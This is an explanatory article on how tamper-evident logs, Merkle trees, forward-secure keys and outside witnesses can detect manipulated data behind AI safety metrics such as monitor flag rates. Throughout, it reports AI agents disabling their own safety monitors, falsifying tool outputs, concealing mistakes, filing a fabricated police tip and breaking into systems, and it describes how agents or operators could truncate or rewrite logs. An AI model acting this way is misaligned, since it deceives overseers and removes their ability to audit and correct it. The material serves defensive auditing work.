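# Tamper-evident logs, reconciliation and the detection of manipulated data behind AI safety metrics

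## How a safety metric is produced and where its data can go wrong

An AI safety metric is a number that people use to judge how safely an AI system behaves, such as a flag rate (the share of an AI agent's actions that an automated monitor marks as suspicious), a refusal rate or a count of incidents. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models through a fictional cybersecurity scenario. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs, as Henrys reported in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*.

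Counts like this depend on records. Software records what an agent does, other software moves and stores the entries, and a person or program later goes through them to produce the count. A mistake or deliberate falsification at any step ends up in the count, and readers can't detect it from the number alone.

The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system, and it usually keeps the logs too. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's computing assets, with each entry describing one event. The source system is where an event happens or is first recorded, such as a model server, a mail gateway or a car's computer. Telemetry is the stream of records that running systems send out about what they do.

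Agents add one more component, a program called the harness. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools: it runs commands, opens web pages and sends email. The model only produces output, which the harness turns into tool calls. The harness also writes the record of the run, as Dai, Yang and colleagues stress in *Hearsay* (2026).

In a constructed example, an agent makes 100,000 tool calls in one day and a monitor flags 250 of them, so the true flag rate is 0.25%. One of the flagged calls is a command, run at 14:07, that reads a password file the agent didn't need for its task.

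### Six steps from the event to the number

The event is the command itself. Later editing cannot undo it, but a count can miss events or be distorted by them even before any record is made. If the agent had read the passwords through a script it started an hour earlier, the harness would have had no tool call to record at 14:07, and a script set to run after midnight would fall into the next day's figures. Someone could also make 100,000 extra harmless calls that day, which would lower the rate to 250 / 200,000, or 0.125%, even though every record was true. It may also be unclear who acted. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which a mail gateway logs four emails from an agent's account while the agent's own log has three. Because the account is shared, the gateway's entry does not show who sent the fourth.

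At capture, a component turns the event into a log entry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for agent developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with traces of the agent's reasoning, and leaves protecting the logs to whoever deploys the agent. Without the parameters, the 14:07 entry would read only "shell command, succeeded", and a later reader could not tell which file the agent opened.

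Whole entries also go missing at capture. OpenAI saw several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Entries are also lost in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, which accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, Dai and colleagues found that 19 had records with missing tool calls. Across five harnesses, their checks found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

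A harness can also log a call that never took place, record a failed test as passed, or write a record too late. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) relays the advice that a system should create each record when the event happens, not reconstruct it after the whole job is over.

The entry then travels from the source system to a central store, often through a buffer and a collecting service. A full buffer drops entries. A collector that receives no acknowledgement may send the same entry twice, so that one flagged call is recorded as two. Long fields can be cut short, a collector can stamp an entry with the name of the wrong machine, and a wrong clock can date the 14:07 command to the wrong day. If the entry arrives after the operator has computed the day's rate, that rate omits it.

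Storage is usually the longest stage, so it gives the most people a chance to alter the entry. Anyone with write access to the database can delete it, edit it or insert a backdated one beside it. Careless handling does similar damage. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a server's log of approvals for one hour is lost in a storage migration. An auditor who then finds no approval for an email sent in that hour cannot conclude that nobody approved it. Scarfone and Souppaya also count disposal as an ordinary part of managing logs, which makes improper deletion harder to spot.

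Transformation turns the raw entries into a table whose rows someone can count. Programs remove duplicates, filter out test traffic, join entries from different systems and attach labels. In the example, this step attaches the monitor's verdict, "flagged" or "passed", to the tool call. A filter that is too broad removes real calls, and a join that matches an entry twice adds calls that never happened. If the monitor times out, the call may get the label "passed" by default, or have no label until the next day.

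Some labellers are AI models, and the material they read can sway them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used models to help analyse what OpenAI agents had done when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called "very credulous". A monitor with the same weakness would pass the 14:07 command if the agent had written a plausible excuse for it.

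The last step is to calculate the metric. The result can mislead even when every record is sound, because someone has to choose the unit, the period and the denominator. For example, the same records from the AI Security Institute's tests can be reported as 19 actions or as 10 of 122 runs (8.2%).

Delay is the main weakness of incident counts. An Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a fabricated murder tip on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). Any count of July's incidents that Anthropic made in August would have missed it. One version of METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, and METR adds more as it finds them. A rise in that total could mean that agents are misbehaving more often, or only that more people are looking for incidents.

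### Two faults, almost the same number

Suppose 250 of the day's 100,000 calls were flagged, a true rate of 0.25%. In case A, 2,000 records are lost, including those of 100 flagged calls, and the operator computes 150 / 98,000, or 0.153%. In case B, all the records arrive, but 100 flagged calls are mislabelled "passed", and the operator computes 150 / 100,000, or 0.15%. Either fault lowers the rate by about two fifths, and a reader who sees "0.15%" in a report cannot tell which one occurred, or whether either did.

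Losing records biases a rate when flagged records are lost in a different proportion from the others. A random loss of 2,000 records would remove about five flagged ones and leave 245 / 98,000, which is still 0.25%. Case A biases the rate because 40% of the flagged records were lost, compared with 1.9% of the others. An intruder could cause this by deleting 100 flagged records, along with 1,900 unflagged ones to hide the removal. A collector that drops long records could also cause it, if the monitor's comments make flagged records longer than the rest.

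A log is complete if it covers every event it should, and it has integrity if no entry has changed since it was recorded. In case A, the log is incomplete because 2,000 records are missing. If they were lost in transport, the log still has integrity, because the remaining 98,000 records are exactly as the source system wrote them. In case B, the log is complete because it contains all 100,000 calls, but if somebody changed the labels in the log, it lacks integrity because 100 entries differ from what the monitor first wrote.

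Zhao proves, under a simple model of an agent that writes its own log, that integrity is no substitute for completeness. Even together, they do not ensure that the rate is correct. If the monitor had marked the password command as "passed" from the start, the rate would be wrong even though no record was missing or changed. Auditors of company accounts also check occurrence, meaning whether the recorded events really happened, a distinction Zhao borrows from the auditing standard ISA 315.

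Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as one of six common claims by operators of AI agents. A tamper-proof log is one that nobody can alter, which Zhao says no examination of the records can establish. People may still be able to alter or delete entries in a tamper-evident log, but someone who checks afterwards can detect it. The definition that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites covers modification, deletion and gaps after the event.

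This protection works only if someone checks the log, and it covers an entry only once the entry exists. Dai and colleagues observe that a cryptographic seal shows that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it. The seal does not show whether the record was true when written. A tamper-evident log would therefore expose case B if someone relabelled the entries inside it, but would not help with case A if the records never reached it.

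### Who or what can falsify the data

An intruder has only the access that a stolen password or a compromised component provides. They can use it to erase evidence of the break-in, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives as a reason for logs that resist tampering. Someone who takes over a single harness controls capture on that machine, and probably the entries still waiting there for transport. They can't access the central store unless the same credentials work there.

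Employees can manipulate the data without breaking in. A database administrator can edit stored entries, and the engineer who maintains the labelling code can produce case B by changing one line. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes protecting audit information from unauthorised modification and deletion. But the engineer is authorised to change the labelling code, so an access control would not stop the change, and someone else would have to review it.

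The operator has all of its employees' access combined, and usually the signing keys, so it can consistently rewrite a log and everything computed from it. It also decides what to publish, so it can mislead without altering a record. In September 2026 outside researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers that OpenAI agents had taken over. OpenAI officials had known of the episode for weeks and kept quiet about it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, which cites Reuters. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, a record that OpenAI did not write, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An incident count based on OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed this episode, although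 nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI altered data.

Operators can also limit what outsiders examine. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI confined METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months.

The AI system being measured has whatever access its tools give it, which can be extensive. It may run on the same machine as the harness, with permission to write to the folder that holds the logs, or it may be able to start processes that no monitor watches. It also writes part of the record, its own account of what it did. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that while OpenAI was training its model GPT-5.6 Sol, models aimed to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. In July 2026, agents falsified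 tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts examined for Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves.

A plain fault is an error that nobody intended and that doesn't require anyone to have access to the data. Examples include SWE-agent's missing tool calls, the full buffer and the wrong clock. Faults in a test's set-up also count. Henrys reports that Irregular, a company that runs tests for AI developers, misconfigured an evaluation, which let OpenAI agents connect to the internet. Even if the records from such a test were complete and unaltered, a metric based on them would be misleading, because readers would assume the environment was closed.

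### What to ask of a published figure

A reader who meets a flag rate of 0.15% can put these questions to the operator:

- Who wrote the records? Whether anyone can trust a record depends, for Zhao, on who wrote it and who could change it. If only the harness wrote the entries, the rate is the word of the operator's own software about the operator's own agent.
- Who could change them between 14:07 and publication? A useful answer covers the agent as well as the staff, and gives the moment from which a change would leave a trace.
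- What did nobody record? The log cannot supply this answer. The operator has to explain which actions can bypass the harness, how many entries the collector dropped, and whether any other system counted the same calls.
- How did the operator compute the number? That takes in the definition of a flag, the filters, the cut-off time and the treatment of calls with no verdict. It also takes in the two counts behind the percentage. Given "150 of 98,000", a reader who knows that the agent made 100,000 calls can ask what became of the other 2,000. Given "0.153%", nobody can.

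## How hash chains and Merkle trees expose changes to a log

Tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, which most current systems use, returns 32 bytes whether the input is one log entry or a whole day's records. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing a single character gives an unrelated one.

Security depends on nobody knowing a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash (a collision), or to recover an input from its hash except by guessing. A hash function can lose this security over time. Researchers produced a collision for the older function SHA-1 in 2017.

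Storing each entry's hash beside it would achieve little, because anyone who edits the entry can replace the hash too. A hash chain instead makes each hash depend on everything before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain starts from a fixed value h(0), such as 32 zero bytes. Suppose the log from the example holds three entries:

1. 14:05, agent lists the project folder, "passed"
2. 14:07, agent reads the password file, "flagged"
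3. 14:09, agent runs the project's tests, "passed"

The logging program computes h(1), h(2) and h(3) in turn and stores each with its entry. A verifier later repeats the calculation from h(0) and compares the results with the stored values.

| Change to the log | What the verifier computes | Stored value it fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| Someone relabels entry 2 as "passed" | H(h(1), edited entry 2) | h(2) = H(h(1), original entry 2) |
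| Someone deletes entry 2 | H(h(1), entry 3) | h(3) = H(h(2), entry 3) |
| Someone swaps entries 2 and 3 | H(h(1), entry 3) | h(3) = H(h(2), entry 3) |

If an editor relabels entry 2 and also replaces h(2), the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the logging program computed h(3) from the old h(2). To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every later hash as well. The last hash, called the head, therefore depends on every entry in the log, so anyone who has kept a trustworthy copy of its 32 bytes can detect any change to the entries it covers.

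### Cutting off the end and recomputing the rest

Without a copy of the head, a plain chain has two serious weaknesses, the first of which is truncation. If someone deletes entry 3 and h(3), the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, as they did at 14:08. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in *BioFirewall*, a paper on software that screens AI-generated plans for genome editing, that every prefix of a valid chain is itself valid. A verifier therefore can't tell a truncated log from one that was always that short. Truncation is most useful for hiding the latest events, such as an agent's final actions before its run ended. Removing the 14:07 entry at midnight would also mean dropping the roughly 41,000 entries after it, and somebody would probably notice a log that stops in the early afternoon.

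Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested edits, deletions and reorderings at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic agent events. With a plain chain, their verifier detected every reordering but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last event because no later event contains its hash. The 90% detection rate for edits and deletions depends on the positions they chose, so it is not the chance of catching a real tamperer, who could pick the last event every time.

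The other weakness is that the formula contains no secret. Anyone who can write to the whole log can relabel entry 2, recompute h(2), h(3) and every later hash, and leave a chain that still verifies. Recording an event in the chained version of Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype took about 48 microseconds, so at that speed rewriting a day's 100,000 entries would take about five seconds. Their test did not include this attack. The verifier detected changes to the next-to-last event because the test program had not recomputed the old hash carried by the last event.

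Ali and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their release, where one administrator controls both the log and the verifier. The chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without full privileges, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

Storing a small amount of information outside the log addresses both weaknesses. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on the stored state of autonomous agents, describes a checkpoint that authenticates the chain's latest hash and the number of entries it covers. A log with fewer entries than a retained checkpoint records will fail the check. The checkpoint must be kept out of the tamperer's reach, so an outside party must hold it to detect an operator rewriting its own log.

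### Adding a key

A secret key also stops people from recomputing the chain. A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint that depends on both the data and a key, so only someone with the key can produce a valid one. HMAC, the usual construction, builds a MAC from an ordinary hash function. In a keyed chain, each entry carries a MAC over its number, its content and the previous MAC.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested such a chain on a log of human decisions about whether a halted AI agent may resume. He tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each:

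- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing a MAC with random characters
- forging the first entry's MAC and copying the forgery into the second entry, so that the link between them looked intact

The verifier caught all 500 changes, which is good evidence that the code works. But each method breaks the same check every time, so the result is closer to five tests than to 500.

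None of the five tampering methods removed entries from the end of the log. If the tenth entry were removed, the other nine would still have valid MACs, and the verifier would accept them unless it was checking for ten entries. The tamperer also never had the key. Any program that appends entries must be able to use the key, so an intruder who takes over that program can recompute the chain as easily as an unkeyed one. In Fernandez's system, the person who makes each decision also signs it, so someone with only the log key could drop a decision but could not forge one.

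*RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested 8,400 altered sets of agent records, including 960 truncated accounts of runs and 1,056 truncated flat logs. The checking software never wrongly concluded that the records supported a claim. It returns "unknown" when a chain is broken or evidence is missing, which is a safe way to fail but does not establish that anyone truncated the log.

### Keys that the machine erases

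The key usually has to be on the machine that writes the log, where an intruder will find it. Bellare and Yee (1997) addressed this problem by defining forward integrity, the property that someone who steals the current key still cannot alter earlier entries without detection. *EmLog* (2017) describes their scheme as replacing the key at regular intervals. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) presents a method that needs little computation and protects all entries made before an intruder takes over. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps.

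The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A(0). For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

1. It extends the hash chain with the new entry.
2. It computes a MAC of the new chain hash with the current key, A(i), and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases A(i).

The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can derive every later key and check every MAC. A correct MAC on one chain hash also authenticates all the entries before it.

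Suppose the 14:07 entry is number 58,800, and an intruder takes over the logging machine at 15:00, just after entry 62,500. The intruder finds A(62,501) in memory. To relabel the 14:07 entry and give it a valid MAC, they would need A(58,800), which the machine erased almost an hour earlier. Nobody can run H backwards even once, and getting from A(62,501) back to A(58,800) would take 3,701 such steps.

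The entries after 15:00 have no such protection. The intruder can compute every later key from A(62,501) by running H forwards, as the machine would have done, so false entries pass verification just as true ones do. Schneier and Kelsey regard this as a limit on any security measure, since an attacker who controls a machine can make it write anything.

An intruder who breaks in after the machine has written an entry but before it has erased that entry's key can change the entry without detection. If each key lasts an hour, the intruder can change every entry from the current hour. The machine must also destroy every copy of its old keys, because an intruder who finds one in a backup can forge everything from that key onwards.

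Readers of a safety metric also need to know who keeps A(0), because whoever holds it can derive every key and rewrite the log from the first entry. If the operator runs both machines, the scheme protects the operator from intruders, and perhaps from its own agents, but does not protect outsiders from the operator.

Truncation also remains a problem. The intruder at 15:00 can delete everything since 14:07 but cannot write replacements, because they lack the keys for those entries. Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing record and then destroy the last key, so a finished log without a valid closing record is suspect. While the log is still open, a shortened version looks like the log of a machine that has been idle or offline.

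*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) warns that when a system stores unencrypted authentication tags next to readable entries, an intruder can truncate the log by deleting the latest entries, because the earlier ones still match their tags. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the tags. Other designs merge the tags into a single running signature over the whole log, which an intruder cannot restore to an earlier state. However, *Accountability of Things* (2023) notes that one such scheme, BAF, requires a lot of computation to verify and does not let an auditor check individual entries.

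### Proving one entry with a few hashes

Chains are also slow to audit. To prove that the 14:07 entry belongs to a chain with a given head, the operator has to supply every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, reduces this to a handful of hashes. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                      root
              /                  \
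          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of entry 1, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and so on up to the root, which commits to all eight entries and their order. Suppose an auditor already has the root and asks whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator sends entry 3 and three hashes:

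- h4
- h12
- h5678

The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log at that position. To pass off an altered entry 3, the operator would have to find a hash collision. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which helps when they contain private data.

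Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to such an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of a million entries (roughly 2^20, or 1,048,576) therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined trees with chains by sealing every 100 events into a Merkle tree and chaining the roots together. Their verifier caught the edits and deletions at all ten positions, including the last event, because it compared each event with the hash the system had committed when it sealed the batch. The trees did not help against a complete rival version of the log, because such a version is internally consistent. The verifier caught it only by comparing its roots with roots the system had published elsewhere.

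### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one version of a log. An operator could issue a root at noon, rewrite an entry, and issue a new root at midnight that is just as valid. A consistency proof rules out such a rewrite by showing that the old log is a prefix of the new one.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, devised a Merkle tree, the history tree, that makes such proofs short. Suppose the log had six entries at noon and has eight at midnight. The noon tree has a fixed placeholder, "empty", where h78 will later go:

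noon root = H(h1234, H(h56, empty))

midnight root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))

The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines h1234 and h56 to rebuild the noon root, then adds h78 to rebuild the midnight root. If both match the roots the auditor already holds, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had relabelled entry 3 in the afternoon, the midnight tree would contain a different h1234, and no single value for h1234 would produce both roots. An operator who had cut the log to five entries could not produce a proof either, so an auditor who keeps the noon root and the number of entries at noon will also catch truncation.

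To test the design, Crosby and Wallach collected four million events from 13 of their department's servers and replayed them 20 times, which gave a log of 80 million. Their prototype needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in this log, while a hash chain would need about 800 MB on average. The 3 KB proof was larger than a bare list of hashes, partly because each hash came with 20 bytes of searchable information about the events below it.

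| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding events, with a signature on every new root | 1,750 per second |
| Adding events, with another processor doing the signing | 10,500 per second |
| Size of a consistency proof | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |
| Producing consistency proofs | 10,500 to 18,000 per second |
| Producing inclusion proofs for recent events held in memory | 8,600 per second |
| Producing inclusion proofs for events anywhere in the log | 32 per second |
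| Extra storage for the tree | 13.6 GB on top of 14.0 GB of events |

These results came from one core of a desktop processor from the 2000s. An agent that makes 100,000 tool calls a day produces a little over one per second, so the prototype could have logged about 1,500 such agents. Signing took 83% of the processing time for new events, and an operator can reduce that by signing one root for a whole batch. The rate of proofs dropped steeply to 32 per second because the full log did not fit in memory and the prototype had to wait for the disk. Storage is the more lasting problem, since the tree nearly doubled the log's size.

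Crosby and Wallach stress that the party keeping the log can tamper with the events under a root if it knows that nobody will ever audit that root. Auditors don't have to check every root, but each root must have some chance of being checked. Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is honest and that auditors compare the roots they have received.

Each node in their tree can also carry a mark showing whether any entry below it is flagged, and the hashes cover the marks. An auditor checking a flag rate can then ask for all the flagged entries and verify that every branch the operator left out has no mark. An operator who reports 150 flagged calls could prove that its log holds exactly 150. The proof does not cover labels that were wrong when they entered the log or, as Zhao showed for hash chains and signatures, calls that nobody recorded.

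### False alarms from formats and schemas

A hash depends on bytes, and software can write the same information as different bytes. JSON, a common text format for log entries, allows both of these:

```
{"tool": "shell", "flagged": true}
{"flagged": true, "tool": "shell"}
```

Two versions of a log entry can mean the same thing but have different hashes because they differ in spacing, in how accented characters are encoded, or in how numbers are written (1 or 1.0). If the logging program writes one version and the verifier's software rebuilds the other, the check fails even though nobody has changed the log.

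The solution is a canonical form, a set of rules that allows only one way to write each entry. Fernandez uses RFC 8785, a published standard for JSON that sorts the field names, fixes the number format and removes optional spaces. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a deterministic version of CBOR, a compact binary format.

The rules must also give different entries different bytes. A program that joins fields without marking where each one ends turns both "1" and "50" and "15" and "0" into "150". Someone could then swap one pair for the other undetected, because the hash would stay the same. The security proof in *Safety Does Not Compose* explicitly assumes that no two entries share an encoding.

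Schema changes cause false alarms on a larger scale. Suppose an engineer adds a field for the monitor's version number, and the new software fills it with "unknown" whenever it reads an old entry. If the verifier hashes entries in this new form, every entry from before the change fails verification. Staff who see thousands of failures after each software update will learn to ignore them and could miss a real alteration. To avoid this, the operator can keep the exact bytes it first hashed and record the schema version in each entry.

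The operator should record corrections and late results as new entries that refer to the old ones. If the monitor delivers its verdict on the 14:07 command the next morning, filling in a blank field in the original entry would break the chain just as a forgery would.

Detailed error messages make false alarms easier to diagnose. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, reports separately whether a number is missing from the sequence, a link to the previous entry is wrong, or an entry no longer matches its own hash. If thousands of entries fail only the last check, starting on the day of a software update, that suggests a format problem, but a single missing number needs a different explanation.

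### Storage that nobody can overwrite

If an intruder deletes the 14:07 entry and no copy exists, a failed hash check can show that something is missing but cannot restore it. Write-once storage prevents the change because new data can be added but existing data cannot be overwritten or deleted. Schneier and Kelsey give optical disks and paper printouts as examples, and mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Today the storage is often a cloud service with a locked retention period.

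Merkle trees work well with write-once storage. Once a branch of Crosby and Wallach's history tree is full, its hash never changes, so the logging program can write the hash to that storage immediately.

How much protection write-once storage gives depends on who controls it. Many products enforce the write-once rule through software on ordinary disks, and an insider with full privileges and physical access may be able to bypass it. Crosby and Wallach similarly object that the security of commercial write-once appliances depends on the appliance working correctly. An operator can also replace a whole disk with one that holds a rewritten log, and only a root or head kept elsewhere would reveal the swap. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an organisation's internal audits, but not for a dispute in which the operator is one of the parties.

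Storage that keeps everything also conflicts with duties to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* handles this by hashing a digest of each entry's content instead of the encrypted content. The operator can then erase the content, keep the digest, and still verify the chain. On write-once media nobody can erase the content, so the operator has to encrypt it before writing it and destroy the key when deletion is due. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the operator has to destroy the key for a whole batch of entries, because anyone with the batch key can derive each entry's key again.

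## How outside parties stop an operator from rewriting its own log

An operator that holds both the log and its keys can rewrite the log so that it still verifies, unless someone outside the company has kept an earlier root. Operators can provide that root by giving checkpoints to a party they don't control. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's root and number of entries at one moment.

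Suppose the operator sends a checkpoint to outside parties every hour. At 15:00 the log holds 62,500 entries, and the checkpoint records that number and the log's root. Any version of the log with a different entry for 14:07 will have a root at size 62,500 that doesn't match the checkpoint, and the operator cannot take the checkpoint back.

Between 14:07 and 15:00, however, no outside party holds a root that covers the entry, so the operator can change it freely. The interval between checkpoints limits how long the operator has to rewrite an entry. An hour is long enough for an employee to notice an embarrassing entry and edit it by hand. With a checkpoint every minute, they would probably need software already set up to make the change.

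A checkpoint also shows only that an entry existed by 15:00. The operator could have invented it at 14:59 and dated it 14:07. An operator that wants more time can submit its checkpoint late, which Bindschaedler and colleagues list as a limit of their own system. To catch this, someone has to know the schedule and notice the delay.

### Timestamps and newspaper notices

The idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They began with laboratory notebooks, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide, and which a notary may stamp regularly. They wanted an equivalent for digital documents that would work even if the timestamping service was dishonest.

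In Haber and Stornetta's simplest workable scheme, a client sends a hash of a document to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The hash keeps the document private, but the service can still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore linked the certificates. Each certificate contains details of the previous request, and the service tells each client who made the next one. To backdate a document, the service would have to work it into certificates that other clients already hold. Someone who doubts a timestamp can ask the next client for her certificate, then the client after her, and so on. Haber and Stornetta conceded that the service could still prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the challenger.

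Just (1997), in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, found a much easier attack. A dishonest service can fork the chain by attaching a backdated certificate to an old genuine one and continuing from there. A challenger who follows either branch sees nothing wrong. The customer who wants to backdate something needs no accomplice besides the service if he has regularly had meaningless documents stamped, because the service can start the fork at any of them. One of Just's remedies is to publish the stamps widely, and he stresses that the scheme is insecure without such a precaution.

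Bayer, Haber and Stornetta's *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) made publication cheap by merging many documents into one hash tree and printing only its root in a newspaper, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. The paper also describes a company that chains its own accounting records and sends the final hash for each period to an outside service, which is almost exactly what an AI operator would do today. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with Surety's then-current hash in the *New York Times*.

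### Where to lodge a checkpoint

A timestamping authority, as in Haber and Stornetta's simplest scheme, signs any hash it receives without looking at the log. An operator could therefore have two conflicting root hashes stamped on the same day and later produce whichever suited it. A named auditor can do more, because it can demand proof that each checkpoint extends the last and can object when a checkpoint is late. But outsiders then depend on the auditor to keep its copies of the checkpoints and report problems.

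An operator can submit its roots as entries to a transparency log, which is a public append-only log run by another organisation. That organisation might rewrite the log too, but it has less reason to cheat. On a public blockchain, many computers hold copies of one ledger, so no single company should be able to change its history.

| Place | What the parties must trust | Whether two rival roots would come to light |
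|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | Its clock and its signing key | No, since it stamps any hash |
| Named auditor | Its record-keeping and its willingness to report | Yes, if both roots reach the auditor |
| Transparency log | The organisation that runs it, or outside parties that check it | Yes, if someone looks for both entries |
| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available and its history final | Yes, if the operator used one known account |

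Bindschaedler and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they argue that only a blockchain spares the parties to a dispute from agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. A verifier still has to know which account on the chain belongs to the operator, and in their design the operator announces this itself. An operator with a second, unannounced account could anchor a rival log there and later claim it was the real one, unless the verifier had kept the original announcement. They accept that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

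### Two versions of one log

Depositing checkpoints with outside parties doesn't help much if the operator gives different readers different checkpoints, which is called a split view. Suppose that from 14:07 the operator keeps two logs. Log A records the password command as "flagged", and log B records it as "passed". The operator shows A to a government inspector who already knows about the incident, and B to researchers who calculate the flag rate. The operator only appends to each log, so every consistency proof succeeds.

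The inspector and the researchers can detect conflicting histories by comparing their checkpoints, a practice engineers call gossip. If both have a checkpoint for 62,500 entries and the roots differ, the operator's two signatures prove that it signed conflicting histories. If one checkpoint covers 62,500 entries and the other 70,000, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two, which it won't be able to produce. This works only if the inspector and the researchers know about each other and compare checkpoints.

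Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that countersigns a checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness signed. The specification *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the exchange:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, and a consistency proof between them.
2. The witness verifies the operator's signature and compares the old size with its own records.
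3. It verifies the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new checkpoint and only then returns a countersignature with the time.

The witness has to compare and save checkpoints in a single step. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could leave it with the older checkpoint, and it would later accept a log missing the newest entries.

Readers then reject any checkpoint countersigned by fewer than N of the M witnesses. Two rival checkpoints need 2N countersignatures between them, so at least 2N − M witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With 15 witnesses and a quorum (N) of eight, one dishonest witness could be enough for a split view. A quorum of 12 raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed to nine, but then the operator cannot publish an accepted checkpoint whenever four witnesses are offline. A quorum of seven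 gives no guarantee, because the operator could show log A to seven honest witnesses and log B to seven others.

Haber and Stornetta proposed a related scheme in 1991 that used a document's hash to select k clients at random to sign the time. If a fraction ε of clients is dishonest, a forger has to try about (1/ε)^k hashes before every selected client is an accomplice. With one client in ten dishonest and k = 10, that is ten billion attempts. The calculation assumes that the clients are independent of the forger, and a modern quorum of witnesses needs similar independence. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 dedicated witness devices with custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network, and the article calls for more independent organisations. According to transparency.dev, Google was still preparing its production witness in 2026.

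Witnesses don't read the entries, so separate monitors have to judge whether the contents are plausible. An operator might show these monitors an old but genuine checkpoint while other readers rely on newer entries. The witness specification doesn't prevent this, and its drafters were still discussing how to do so.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority gives a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency in response to a 2011 attack in which intruders obtained false certificates from the Dutch authority DigiNotar.

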